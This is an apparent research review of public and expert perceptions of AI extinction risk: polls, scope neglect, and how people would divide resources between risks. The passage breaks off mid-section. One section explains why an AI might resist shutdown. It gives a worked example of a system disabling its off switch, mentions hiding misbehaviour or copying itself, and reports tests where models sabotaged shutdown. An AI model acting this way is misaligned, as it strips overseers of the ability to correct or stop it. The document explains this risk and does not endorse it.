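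Petrova also describes a new analysis in the journal version that divided the scenarios into two broad clusters. The first contained supportive systems, such as health monitors, which both groups generally liked. The second contained systems that act on their own authority, for example by making political decisions or directing wars. The public was more likely than experts to treat everything in the second cluster as one severe threat. American voters' likelihood ratings similarly tended to rise and fall together, and general worry may partly explain both patterns.

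The German survey dates from early 2023, just after ChatGPT became famous, so its scores are a poor guide to how worried Germans are now. A 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, cited in *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026), also found that experts were more optimistic than the public. The gap appeared in nearly every area and was about 30 points on jobs. But someone can be optimistic about AI's effect on jobs and still fear that AI could cause extinction.

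### What people worry about

Participants in the Clearer Thinking survey instead rated how concerned they were about each issue, from 0 ("Not at all concerned") to 4 ("Extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams second, concentration of power fifth, and ceding control to AI seventh. Superintelligence ranked 13th, just below people passing off AI's work as their own.

Americans' average concern about superintelligence was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as it was for every issue except the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer. Many neighbouring issues were too close to rank reliably, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, so Americans were probably more concerned about scams than about superintelligence.

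The item on ceding control described a gradual process in which algorithms make more and more of society's decisions, such as what people watch on YouTube. This is different from losing control, since people might dislike the process a good deal and still believe they could switch the algorithms off.

The short definition of superintelligence described it as "hypothetical" and said it might harm humanity, but didn't mention extinction. About half of the participants also read a longer description, which finished with the possible end of all life on Earth. Across the 16 issues, people who read the longer descriptions were only 0.14 points more concerned, a difference that could be due to chance.

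Scams may rank so high because people can easily imagine one. A mother who reads that criminals have cloned children's voices to ask their parents for money can picture the phone call, but she may find it much harder to picture a superintelligence or think of anything she could do about it. However, the survey had no questions about likelihood or severity, so it can't show why superintelligence ranked so low.

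More people were also highly concerned about AI's effects on society (55%) than about its effects on their own lives (35%), Travis M. reports. A reader who sees only the 55% figure could easily mistake concern about society for personal fear.

### Does familiarity lower fear?

The nuclear studies compared hazards with one another, and did not show that people who know more about a particular hazard fear it less. So even if people fear AI partly because it is unfamiliar, we can't infer from these studies that they will fear it less as they get to know it.

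Comparing experts with the public doesn't settle the matter either, because the two groups differ in more than knowledge. In the American study, 84% of the experts were men, compared with about half of the voters, and the experts were younger, with an average age of 32 versus 44. Clearer Thinking found that women were slightly more concerned about AI than men, which might account for a little of the gap. The experts also chose careers in AI, and people who thought it likely to kill everyone might be less inclined to do that.

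"Familiarity" also covers several things. A retired teacher might ask a chatbot for recipes every day without knowing how it works. An engineer who trains such systems might never have read an argument that they could become dangerous, and a philosophy student might know those arguments well but be unable to program.

Using AI probably makes people see more good in it. Lee and colleagues, cited in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), found that people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, while people who knew more about it saw greater risks. By the affect heuristic, seeing more benefits should also make users less afraid of AI. Consistent with this, members of the German public who thought AI more useful also tended to think it less risky (a correlation of −0.64, against −0.30 among experts). But people who already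 like AI are also more likely to use it, which may explain some of the link between use and perceived benefits.

Using AI does not teach people about all its dangers. Li and colleagues showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants widely recognised failures visible in its answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that began with its developers, such as collecting data improperly. The researchers concluded that someone can be good at using AI and still be unaware of harmful ways companies develop it. The study covered everyday harms, so extending its conclusion to extinction is a guess.

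Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four ideas from machine learning, such as logistic regression, and four from AI safety. One of the AI safety ideas was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their final goals are. Of the experts, 63% said they had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, compared with 2% for logistic regression.

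The least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety ideas, and the most concerned knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did.

Field took this to mean that efforts to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts. But about ten of his respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through a fellowship. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics gave it 3.27. A few people who know the arguments and accept them could produce much of the correlation. Worry may also come before knowledge, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers than people who think the subject is silly.

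Clearer Thinking asked members of the public a vaguer question, how much they knew about AI, and found almost no correlation between their answers and how concerned they were (−0.06). People may have misjudged their own knowledge. Four of the 403 described themselves as world-class experts, which seems implausibly high. They may also have had different kinds of knowledge in mind. If using chatbots makes people a little less worried and reading about the risks makes them a little more worried, the two effects could cancel out when one question covers both.

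The claim that familiarity lowers fear is therefore most plausible for familiarity gained by using AI, while the evidence suggests that familiarity with the risk arguments raises fear. None of these studies measured use, technical knowledge and knowledge of the arguments in the same people and then asked them how likely they think extinction is, which a proper test would require.

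## AI that resists being shut down: what people know and believe

Most of the AI experts Field surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, but its best-known example takes no expertise to follow. An AI system pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off, so it may resist being shut down.

Suppose an insurer gives an AI system 1,000 claims to process, and the system takes whatever action it predicts will get the most claims processed. It predicts a 10% chance that the staff will switch it off halfway through. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to process 950 claims (90% of 1,000 plus 10% of 500). If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as processing ten claims, it can expect to process 990. It therefore disables the switch because doing so gets more claims processed, not because it is afraid or wants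 to live.

The argument shows only that a system *may* resist. If disabling the switch took as long as processing 60 claims, the system's expected total after disabling it would be 940, so it would leave the switch alone. It would also do so if it had no information about the switch, couldn't reach it, or had a second, stronger goal of letting the staff stop it. Engineers can try to build in such a goal, but it would have to work in situations they hadn't foreseen.

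Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks superintelligent machines will have no desire for self-preservation. He may be right, but the insurer's system has no such desire either, and stays on only because that gets claims processed. A better objection is that future systems won't choose their actions by predicting what best serves a goal, or that engineers will find a reliable way to make them accept shutdown. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that since 2025, researchers have reported tests in which some AI models sabotaged instructions to shut down.

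Many people believe that you can always pull the plug on an AI. That is true of a laptop on a desk and, as Broad and Metz note, of today's AI systems. But somebody first has to notice the misbehaviour, decide that it is bad enough to justify a shutdown, and accept losing whatever work the system does. A system that could predict a shutdown might hide its misbehaviour, argue against the shutdown, or copy itself to other computers first. Researchers who study how to stop AI systems treat cutting the power as only one part of the problem, and also look at controls over specialised chips and over access to the running model.

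An AI could resist being shut down without having feelings, just as a chess program defends its king for a whole game without minding whether it loses. But another common intuition is that only a conscious being would resist. This is a natural assumption, since the creatures people have seen struggle for their lives are animals, which feel fear.

### What Americans know about it

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a survey that covered AI resisting shutdown. For the survey report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. For each item on a list of things AI might do, respondents said whether AI can already do it, will be able to within two to three years, in four to nine, or in ten or more, or never will. They could also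 say they weren't sure.

Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't run a successful company or feel genuine emotions. But just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

This doesn't mean most Americans think AI can't resist being shut down. Someone who answered "within 2-3 years" presumably got the item wrong, but may be more worried about AI resisting shutdown than someone who got it right. "Not sure" is also a fair answer from someone who hasn't followed AI research, since the test results were less than a year old.

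The right answer also depends on what "can" means. A model that interferes with a shutdown instruction in a test has acted to prevent its shutdown. But a respondent who knows about that test might still say AI can't prevent its shutdown, because she doubts any system could stop its makers from turning it off. The Future of Life Institute decided which answers were correct, and it is not a neutral judge. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents the institute's campaign against superintelligence.

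Bryson Gillette scored everyone out of 16 on what AI can already do. About 24% of people got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got fewer than 8. High scorers were much more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop superhuman AI:

| Good reason not to develop superhuman AI | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems could become impossible to control | 77% | 52% |
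| Humanity could go extinct | 79% | 48% |

Low scorers were also less likely to see the benefits as good reasons to develop it, so part of the gap may come from people who had no firm opinion about anything on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was only 10 points for solving major scientific problems (69% against 59%) but 31 points for extinction.

The survey doesn't show that knowledge makes people worry. Some of its items were about harmful things AI can do, so a person who assumes the worst of AI would get those right without knowing anything about it. The survey also didn't ask how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably call the risk a very good reason not to build superhuman AI.

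People who used AI often or considered themselves experts tended to share the low scorers' views. They supported regulation but were more open to letting technology companies take part in it. This fits the earlier evidence that using AI and knowing about its dangers have different effects.

A university survey conducted the same month came closer to measuring the belief that machines simply obey. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of these, 41.5% agreed, 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% did neither. The team had just described generative AI to respondents as "a tool", which may have encouraged them to agree.

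People don't apply this belief consistently. In the same set of questions, 65% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one person in fifteen agreed both that AI only does what it's told and that it should be held responsible. Some of them may have meant the companies that make it.

### Why some people reject the extinction warning

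In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 new participants online for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* and asked them to explain their answers in their own words.

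The researchers analysed the comments from the 342 people who disagreed. One researcher labelled the themes in the comments, and a second reviewed the labels and labelled the comments again. A comment could have several labels, but only for things it explicitly said. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as denying that AI could cause extinction.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people |
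|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will remain under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of it (not sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough) | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

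Both intuitions about shutdown appear in the comments. One person admitted not fully understanding AI but couldn't see why the computer running it "cannot just be shut off". Another thought AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't feel emotion. A third argued that companies must already have full control of AI, since they can filter out illegal and sexual content.

Only about 30 of the people who disagreed (8.8%) mentioned human control, but many more may believe that humans can control AI. People tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and this statement invited them to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who wrote that nuclear war is worse may also have been certain that you can unplug a computer. When Eom and colleagues asked people directly about a similar belief, 41.5% agreed, though some people will agree with almost any statement that sounds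 reasonable. The two figures also come from different populations, so the true share of disagreers who rely on human control could be well above 8.8% and still far below 41.5%.

Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. Someone might dislike the statement because it sounds hysterical, then look for a more respectable objection, such as that people could simply switch the AI off. If so, explaining why an AI might resist being shut down would answer his objection without changing his mind. People may also have several reasons, each of which would be enough for them to disagree.

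This caveat makes the table weaker evidence of what causes disagreement, but it is still decent evidence of which objections people find natural. Researchers could test whether the belief in control matters by explaining the shutdown argument to a random half of a group of sceptics and checking whether that half then judges extinction more likely than the other half does. Rethink Priorities recommends testing what happens when people hear replies to such misconceptions.

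### What 86% support for an off switch means

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters recruited from online panels (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of these voters, 86% agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. Support was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

The result is weak evidence of whether voters expect AI to resist being shut down. Someone who fears that AI will resist its operators would probably support a rule requiring an off switch, but so would someone who assumes every machine has one and sees no harm in the rule. The person who asked Rethink Priorities why AI can't just be shut off would probably support it too.

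The institute's summary also goes beyond the off-switch item, which didn't mention building AI. According to the summary, voters say the most powerful systems should be built only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. In a separate item about building AI, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

That figure depends heavily on voters not being offered an alternative. Elsewhere in the survey, voters considered a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research has proved it safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but when it was compulsory safety measures, only 21% did. A voter could consistently accept AI more powerful than today's and reject AI smarter than humans. Still, many of the 82% may have wanted caution in general, which compulsory safety measures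 would satisfy.

The remaining item on control combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure this risk is addressed. Some 84% agreed, but voters who accepted only one of the claims had no way to say so. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many voters think the risk is serious. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll from about a week earlier in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Extinction is a narrower fear than loss of control, but the comparison shows that support for precautions can far exceed belief in the worst outcome.

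The institute asked voters only whether they agreed with the three items on control, whereas most of its policy questions gave arguments on both sides or made voters choose between two approaches. It could have included the counterarguments that a guaranteed off switch could slow development or be used by hackers. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used balanced wording on this subject, telling people that some experts fear AI programs could become uncontrollable and that others think this fear is exaggerated.

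Like the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group. Its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* says the group was founded "to advocate for ethical oversight of AI". The institute did publish all its questions, and in 2023 it paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some earlier ones, with similar results. But YouGov used identical wording, so the repeat supports the institute's choice of panel but can't show whether the wording leads people towards an answer.

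A few days after the institute's survey, pollsters for Fox News asked registered voters whether they control technology or technology controls them. 79% said they were in control, the same as nearly 30 years before (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). Most were probably thinking of their phones, and people can feel fully in charge of their phones while still wanting an off switch on an AI system they have never seen.

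### Does seeing a mind in the machine make it frightening?

People often credit AI with some sort of mind. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Americans rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far the average AI has intentions (mean 4.04) and how far the average robot has consciousness (mean 3.23). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews earlier research, which likewise found that people see more agency (the ability to plan and act) than experience (the ability to feel) in AI.

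The argument that an AI could resist being shut down requires only that the AI have agency. But people who think resistance also requires feelings will judge the risk by whether they think AI has them. Someone who believes her chatbot is a little bit conscious can easily imagine it wanting to stay alive, while someone who is sure it is only software may find the scenario absurd.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this in four experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. In the first experiment, one group learned that Corion acts independently and can turn itself on at any time. In their example, a cool breeze prompts Corion to switch itself on and abandon its sums to read about wind. The other group learned that Corion stays off until someone turns it on.

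People who had read about the independent Corion agreed more strongly that AI may be harmful to people, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is a small effect (0.28 standard deviations). In the second experiment, describing Corion as having rich feelings rather than none raised perceived harm by about the same amount (0.32). Across all four experiments, however, autonomy had the stronger effect on perceived threat, and the effect of feelings was inconsistent. So people can find an AI threatening because it acts independently, even when they haven't been told that it has feelings.

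But participants' judgments of the two qualities were linked. On a 100-point scale, people who read that Corion was independent rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher than the other group did. Those who read that it had feelings rated its independence about 37 points higher than those who read that it had none. This may help explain why many people take "it isn't conscious" as a reason to think AI is harmless. If they assume that feelings and independence come together, denying one will make them doubt the other. However, no group read a neutral description, so it is unclear whether saying that Corion had feelings raised its independence ratings or saying that it had none lowered them.

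The questions about harm were also general. Pauketat's team asked, for example, whether AI may harm future generations, but not whether it would resist shutdown or cause extinction. All participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which might have led some to think it held a grudge.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans questions about AI before and after they read several pages of articles. Some questions were about losing control, including whether "humans may no longer be able to turn them off" once AI systems are advanced enough. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same article with the human-like language removed, so it referred instead to "the mechanisms" behind the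 models.

The difference in wording had little or no effect on people's views. The team used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so this is better evidence of a small or absent effect than simply failing to find one. They also gave 97 people articles that warned of catastrophe, and these changed people's views substantially. Opinions being too fixed to change in one sitting therefore can't explain why the wording had so little effect.

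The two studies are compatible because Pauketat's team varied what people were told an AI could do, while Hou's team varied only the wording. Journalists who write that a model "thinks" may therefore frighten readers less than critics suppose, at least in one article. Neither study followed people who talk to a chatbot every evening for a year, and they might come to see it as someone who would mind being turned off.

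### Films that make it vivid and silly

Fiction about machines that turn on people is older than computers. Pauketat and colleagues note that the word "robot" first appeared in a play in which robots rebel. Films have since made the idea familiar to most people. In a 2016 CBS survey, only 19% of respondents had seen none of the AI films listed, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020).

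An easily remembered film should make an AI rebellion seem more likely, according to the availability heuristic. But it can also make the idea seem silly, because a warning that sounds like the film's plot is easy to dismiss as fiction. A few of Rethink Priorities' respondents reacted this way, including one who remarked that worried people "watch a little too many sci fi movies".

Films also give people a particular version of the danger to accept or reject. In *The Terminator*, the AI hates humanity and sends killer robots after it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that critics often attack this sort of plot as though it were the serious argument, which is mostly about machines that are indifferent to people. The insurer's system is one example, since it has no hostility toward the staff who want to switch it off. A viewer who rightly finds a hateful computer implausible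 may think she has also ruled out the danger from an indifferent one.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is closer to the real argument. Its computer, HAL, turns on the astronauts who plan to disconnect it, and explains that the mission is too important for them to jeopardise. But HAL also says that it is afraid as the surviving astronaut shuts it down. A viewer could conclude that HAL killed to protect its mission or out of fear, and only the first explanation would help her understand how a machine without feelings might resist being shut down.

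Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether films change people's judgement of the risk, because viewing figures and a handful of comments can't show this. They could, for instance, remind a random half of the participants of *The Terminator* before asking everyone how likely AI is to resist shutdown. They would have to compare the spread of the answers as well as the averages, because the average might not change if the reminder made half of that group more worried and the other half more dismissive.

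## How bad extinction seems, and how people divide effort against it

Beliefs about off switches and killer robots mostly affect how likely people think an AI disaster is. People can judge separately how bad it would be, even if they find the whole idea absurd. Oddly, the public in the German survey rated AI destroying humanity as less bad than criminals misusing AI. Other psychologists have asked more directly how bad extinction would be, usually without naming a cause.

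### The first 80% and the last 20%

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether it is worse to lose the first 99% of people or the last 1%. He thought losing the last 1% was worse, because those survivors could have rebuilt civilisation, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

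*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) was the first study to test this prediction. It put a version of the question to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, replacing the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst, namely no catastrophe, 80% dead and everyone dead. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The team counted people who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

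If only the deaths matter, losing the first 80% of the eight billion people alive is four times as bad as losing the last 20% (6.4 billion deaths against 1.6 billion). But losing the last 20% also means losing everyone who would have lived later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity could have at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives of normal length. If so, losing the last 20% would be worse even if each lost future life mattered only one two-millionth as much as a death today.

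Parfit's prediction was right. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. The team also gave other groups one of four altered versions:

- *Zebras:* the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras instead of its people.
- *Sterilisation:* it kills nobody, but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- *Reminder:* a short text asks people to consider the long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from losing 80% but would have no future if everyone died.
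- *Very good future:* if humanity survives, it will live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, in a world "better than today in every conceivable way".

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

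The rise for sterilisation among Americans could be due to chance, but the other rises are too large for that. The percentages leave out people who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. These people made up 17% of the British group that saw the original version. Including them gives British figures of 19% for the original version and 67% for the very good future, so the exclusions don't explain the difference.

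People can give these answers and still care about preventing extinction. In a separate study of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, 78% called extinction bad, and the average answer to how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6 out of 7. People who think extinction is terrible may think a catastrophe with survivors would be nearly as terrible.

The team also recruited people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, many of them through a newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. Of the 28 who answered the original version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The team suggest that this judgement may be a key reason why people devote themselves to preventing extinction. But effective altruists often discuss Parfit's argument, so some of them may have adopted his answer after joining the movement.

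### Do people forget future generations, or not count them?

The team's explanation is that people picture the dead and dying and forget about the long term. The best evidence for this comes from the reminder, which left the death tolls unchanged. With it, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 27 points higher among the British and 21 points higher among Americans. In a blog post about the study, Schubert concluded that laypeople's views on the subject may be rather unstable, partly because most haven't thought about it much.

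Some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted, especially as the words "the long-term consequences" were in bold. Forgetfulness also can't explain why half of the British group and about three-fifths of the American one read the reminder and still thought losing the first 80% was worse.

Some of them may hold the considered moral view that only people who exist count. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but people who never come into existence lose nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right. The American study provides some support for this explanation. Participants were asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint.

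But someone who holds this view strictly shouldn't care how happy future people would be. When asked to imagine a very good future, only 23% of British participants and 33% of American participants still thought that losing the first 80% was worse, so the strict view can't be much more common than that. The answers better fit a milder view, that future people count if their lives would be good enough. Participants in the American study expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to think extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51).

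Even this is uncertain, because the last version changed more than the quality of the future. In that version, humanity would recover fully from losing 80% of its people, while extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone could care a great deal about that loss without caring how many people live in the distant future. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), Americans were given a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. They most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who would die.

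Scope neglect is harder to detect here. The original question can't distinguish a person who counts deaths perfectly from one to whom 6.4 billion deaths and eight billion feel the same, because both will say that losing the first 80% is worse. Insensitivity to the number of deaths also can't explain why the reminder made a difference. People may still be insensitive to how many people would live in the future, but none of the versions gave that number. Testing this would require telling one group that humanity could last another thousand years and another group that it could last a billion.

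The zebra result is ambiguous too. It fits the prediction by Schubert's team that people would feel less for individual zebras and therefore think more about the species. But it could also arise because conservationists have spent decades teaching the public to think of animals as species, and nobody has done the same for humans.

Probably, some people forget the future until someone mentions it, others count future people only if their lives would be good, and a minority don't count them at all. People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to that view. Some of the study's funders, which include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, would also welcome that result. But the team registered the main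 experiments in advance and published their data, so readers can check the results.

For many people, then, a warning that AI could kill everyone may sound little worse than a warning that it could kill most people. The Center for AI Safety's statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, either of which would probably leave survivors. Readers who don't think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe with survivors have less reason to prioritize AI over the other two.

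### Birds and refugees

The standard evidence for scope neglect is the bird experiment, in which people offered only 10% more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. Those numbers spanned the range of bird deaths in real oil spills. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues ran the experiment after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 and reported it in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). They expected the authorities to value the damage by asking people what they would pay to avoid it, and wanted to know whether such answers are valid.

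One explanation, given in *Scope Insensitivity*, is that people respond to a mental image of a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, which is the same however many birds there are. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that the dollar answers in such surveys express attitudes rather than economic preferences. A person's answer reflects how much she minds birds drowning, and she might not mind a hundred times as much when a hundred times as many drown.

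Exxon paid for the bird experiment and stood to gain if surveys of this kind looked unreliable, although a team member has since written that the company put no pressure on them. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* argues that people's answers to such surveys are usually sensitive to scope. But in another study, residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one.

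*Psychophysical numbing* is a related effect, in which saving a given number of lives seems less valuable when more lives are at risk. The name comes from research on the senses, which show a similar pattern. For example, a candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room but hardly any in a bright one.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 162 University of Oregon students to consider sending a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees. The plane could keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day, whether it went to a camp of 11,000 or one of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.5 for the small camp and 4.5 for the large one. They chose to send the plane to the small camp 93% of the time, and to the large one 59% of the time. The team left out students who wrongly believed that the plane would save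 more people in the small camp.

This experiment has replicated well, but another in the same paper has not. In that experiment, students compared a programme to save 4,500 refugees with programmes to improve roads or create jobs, and they favoured the refugee programme more when the camp was small. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in total. They found numbing in both attempts at the plane experiment, but in all three attempts at the refugee experiment, people preferred to help the larger camp.

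Numbing depends a lot on how researchers ask the question. The original team saw this when they asked students how many lives a $10 million treatment would have to save to deserve funding. Most students set a higher minimum for a deadlier disease. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students saw how many lives each treatment would save, more than 60% preferred the treatments that saved the most.

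The bird and refugee studies are only indirect evidence about extinction. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggest that numbing makes it hard to grasp the difference between ten thousand and a million deaths in a nuclear war, but they didn't test this. Their students also judged aid to strangers in another country, whereas extinction would kill the respondents and everyone they know. *The Risks We Dread* proposes that fear works differently when people's own community is in danger. People should then fear a hazard that kills 100 people more than one that kills ten, but fear one that kills 1,000 about as much as one that kills 100. Extending this prediction from a thousand deaths to eight billion is a guess, but if it holds, people would dread extinction little more than a large accident.

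### Larger stakes, same priorities

Coleman and colleagues came closer to testing scope neglect on extinction itself. In January 2023 they asked 1,000 Americans how high the chance of something killing everyone on Earth this century would have to be before reducing it became society's very highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about everyone in a city of one million. Researchers who study charitable giving use this technique to make people notice differences in scale.

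The median answer was 20% among people who considered only extinction and 9.5% among those who considered the city first. The comparison with the city therefore lowered the probability people required, as we would expect if they usually neglect the scale of extinction. But 9.5% is still high if only deaths count, because a 9.5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 760 million expected deaths. Anyone who requires that many should say that even the certain destruction of the city would not qualify.

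The comparison did not clearly change how people wanted society to divide its limited resources. On a scale from −3 (issues such as healthcare and education) to +3 (preventing extinction), their ratings averaged 0.64 with the comparison and 0.54 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In another experiment, the team spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training didn't change their priorities either, or how likely they said extinction would have to be. But it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, perhaps because it included examples of unlikely disasters. A campaigner who used such training to make people take extinction more seriously might therefore leave them thinking it just as severe but less likely.

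People's stated priorities depended much more on whether they were comparing extinction with other issues. When the team asked one group about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The ranking is probably a better guide to what people would give up to reduce the risk.

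Ranking extinction sixth could be rational. Americans in the first group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, and a median of 30% for how high the chance would need to be for extinction to come first. They may also want to help people who are suffering now, or doubt that extra money would reduce the risk by much. The team did not measure either reason in enough detail to say how far it explains the ranking.

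### Why the largest risk deserves extra attention

A government that put extinction first would still have to divide its money between AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to do this and compared it with what people chose.

Suppose humanity faces several independent risks with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Humanity survives only if it escapes all of them, so its chance of survival is the product of the chances of escaping each one:

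chance of survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For example, if one risk is 50% and another is 10%, the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Reducing the larger risk by five percentage points raises this to 49.5% (0.55 × 0.9), while reducing the smaller one by five points raises it only to 47.5% (0.5 × 0.95).

This is because humanity can only go extinct once. Preventing the smaller disaster makes no difference if the larger one kills everyone anyway, which happens half the time, while preventing the larger one makes no difference only one time in ten. In general, reducing a risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by one point multiplied by the chance of surviving all the other risks, and that chance is highest when the risk being reduced is the largest.

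Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and a second would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project helps more, even though the second looks far better. The first raises the chance of surviving both threats from 1.6% to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while the second raises it to 3.2% (4% × 80%).

Some risks are also easier to reduce than others. Elga and colleagues call this a risk's "addressability" and measure it by how many percentage points the whole budget would take off the risk. They propose dividing the chance of surviving each risk by its addressability and spending first on the risk with the lowest result. That spending raises the chance of surviving the risk, so its result rises too. Once it reaches the next lowest result, the two risks should share further spending until they reach the third lowest,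 and so on until the budget runs out.

If spending the whole budget on either risk in the 50% and 10% example would cut that risk by five percentage points, the results would be 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 for the larger risk and 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 for the smaller. Spending everything on the larger risk raises its result to 11, still below 18, so it should get all the money. Splitting the budget evenly would give a 48.6% chance of survival, compared with 49.5% from spending it all on the larger risk.

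### How people spent $100 million

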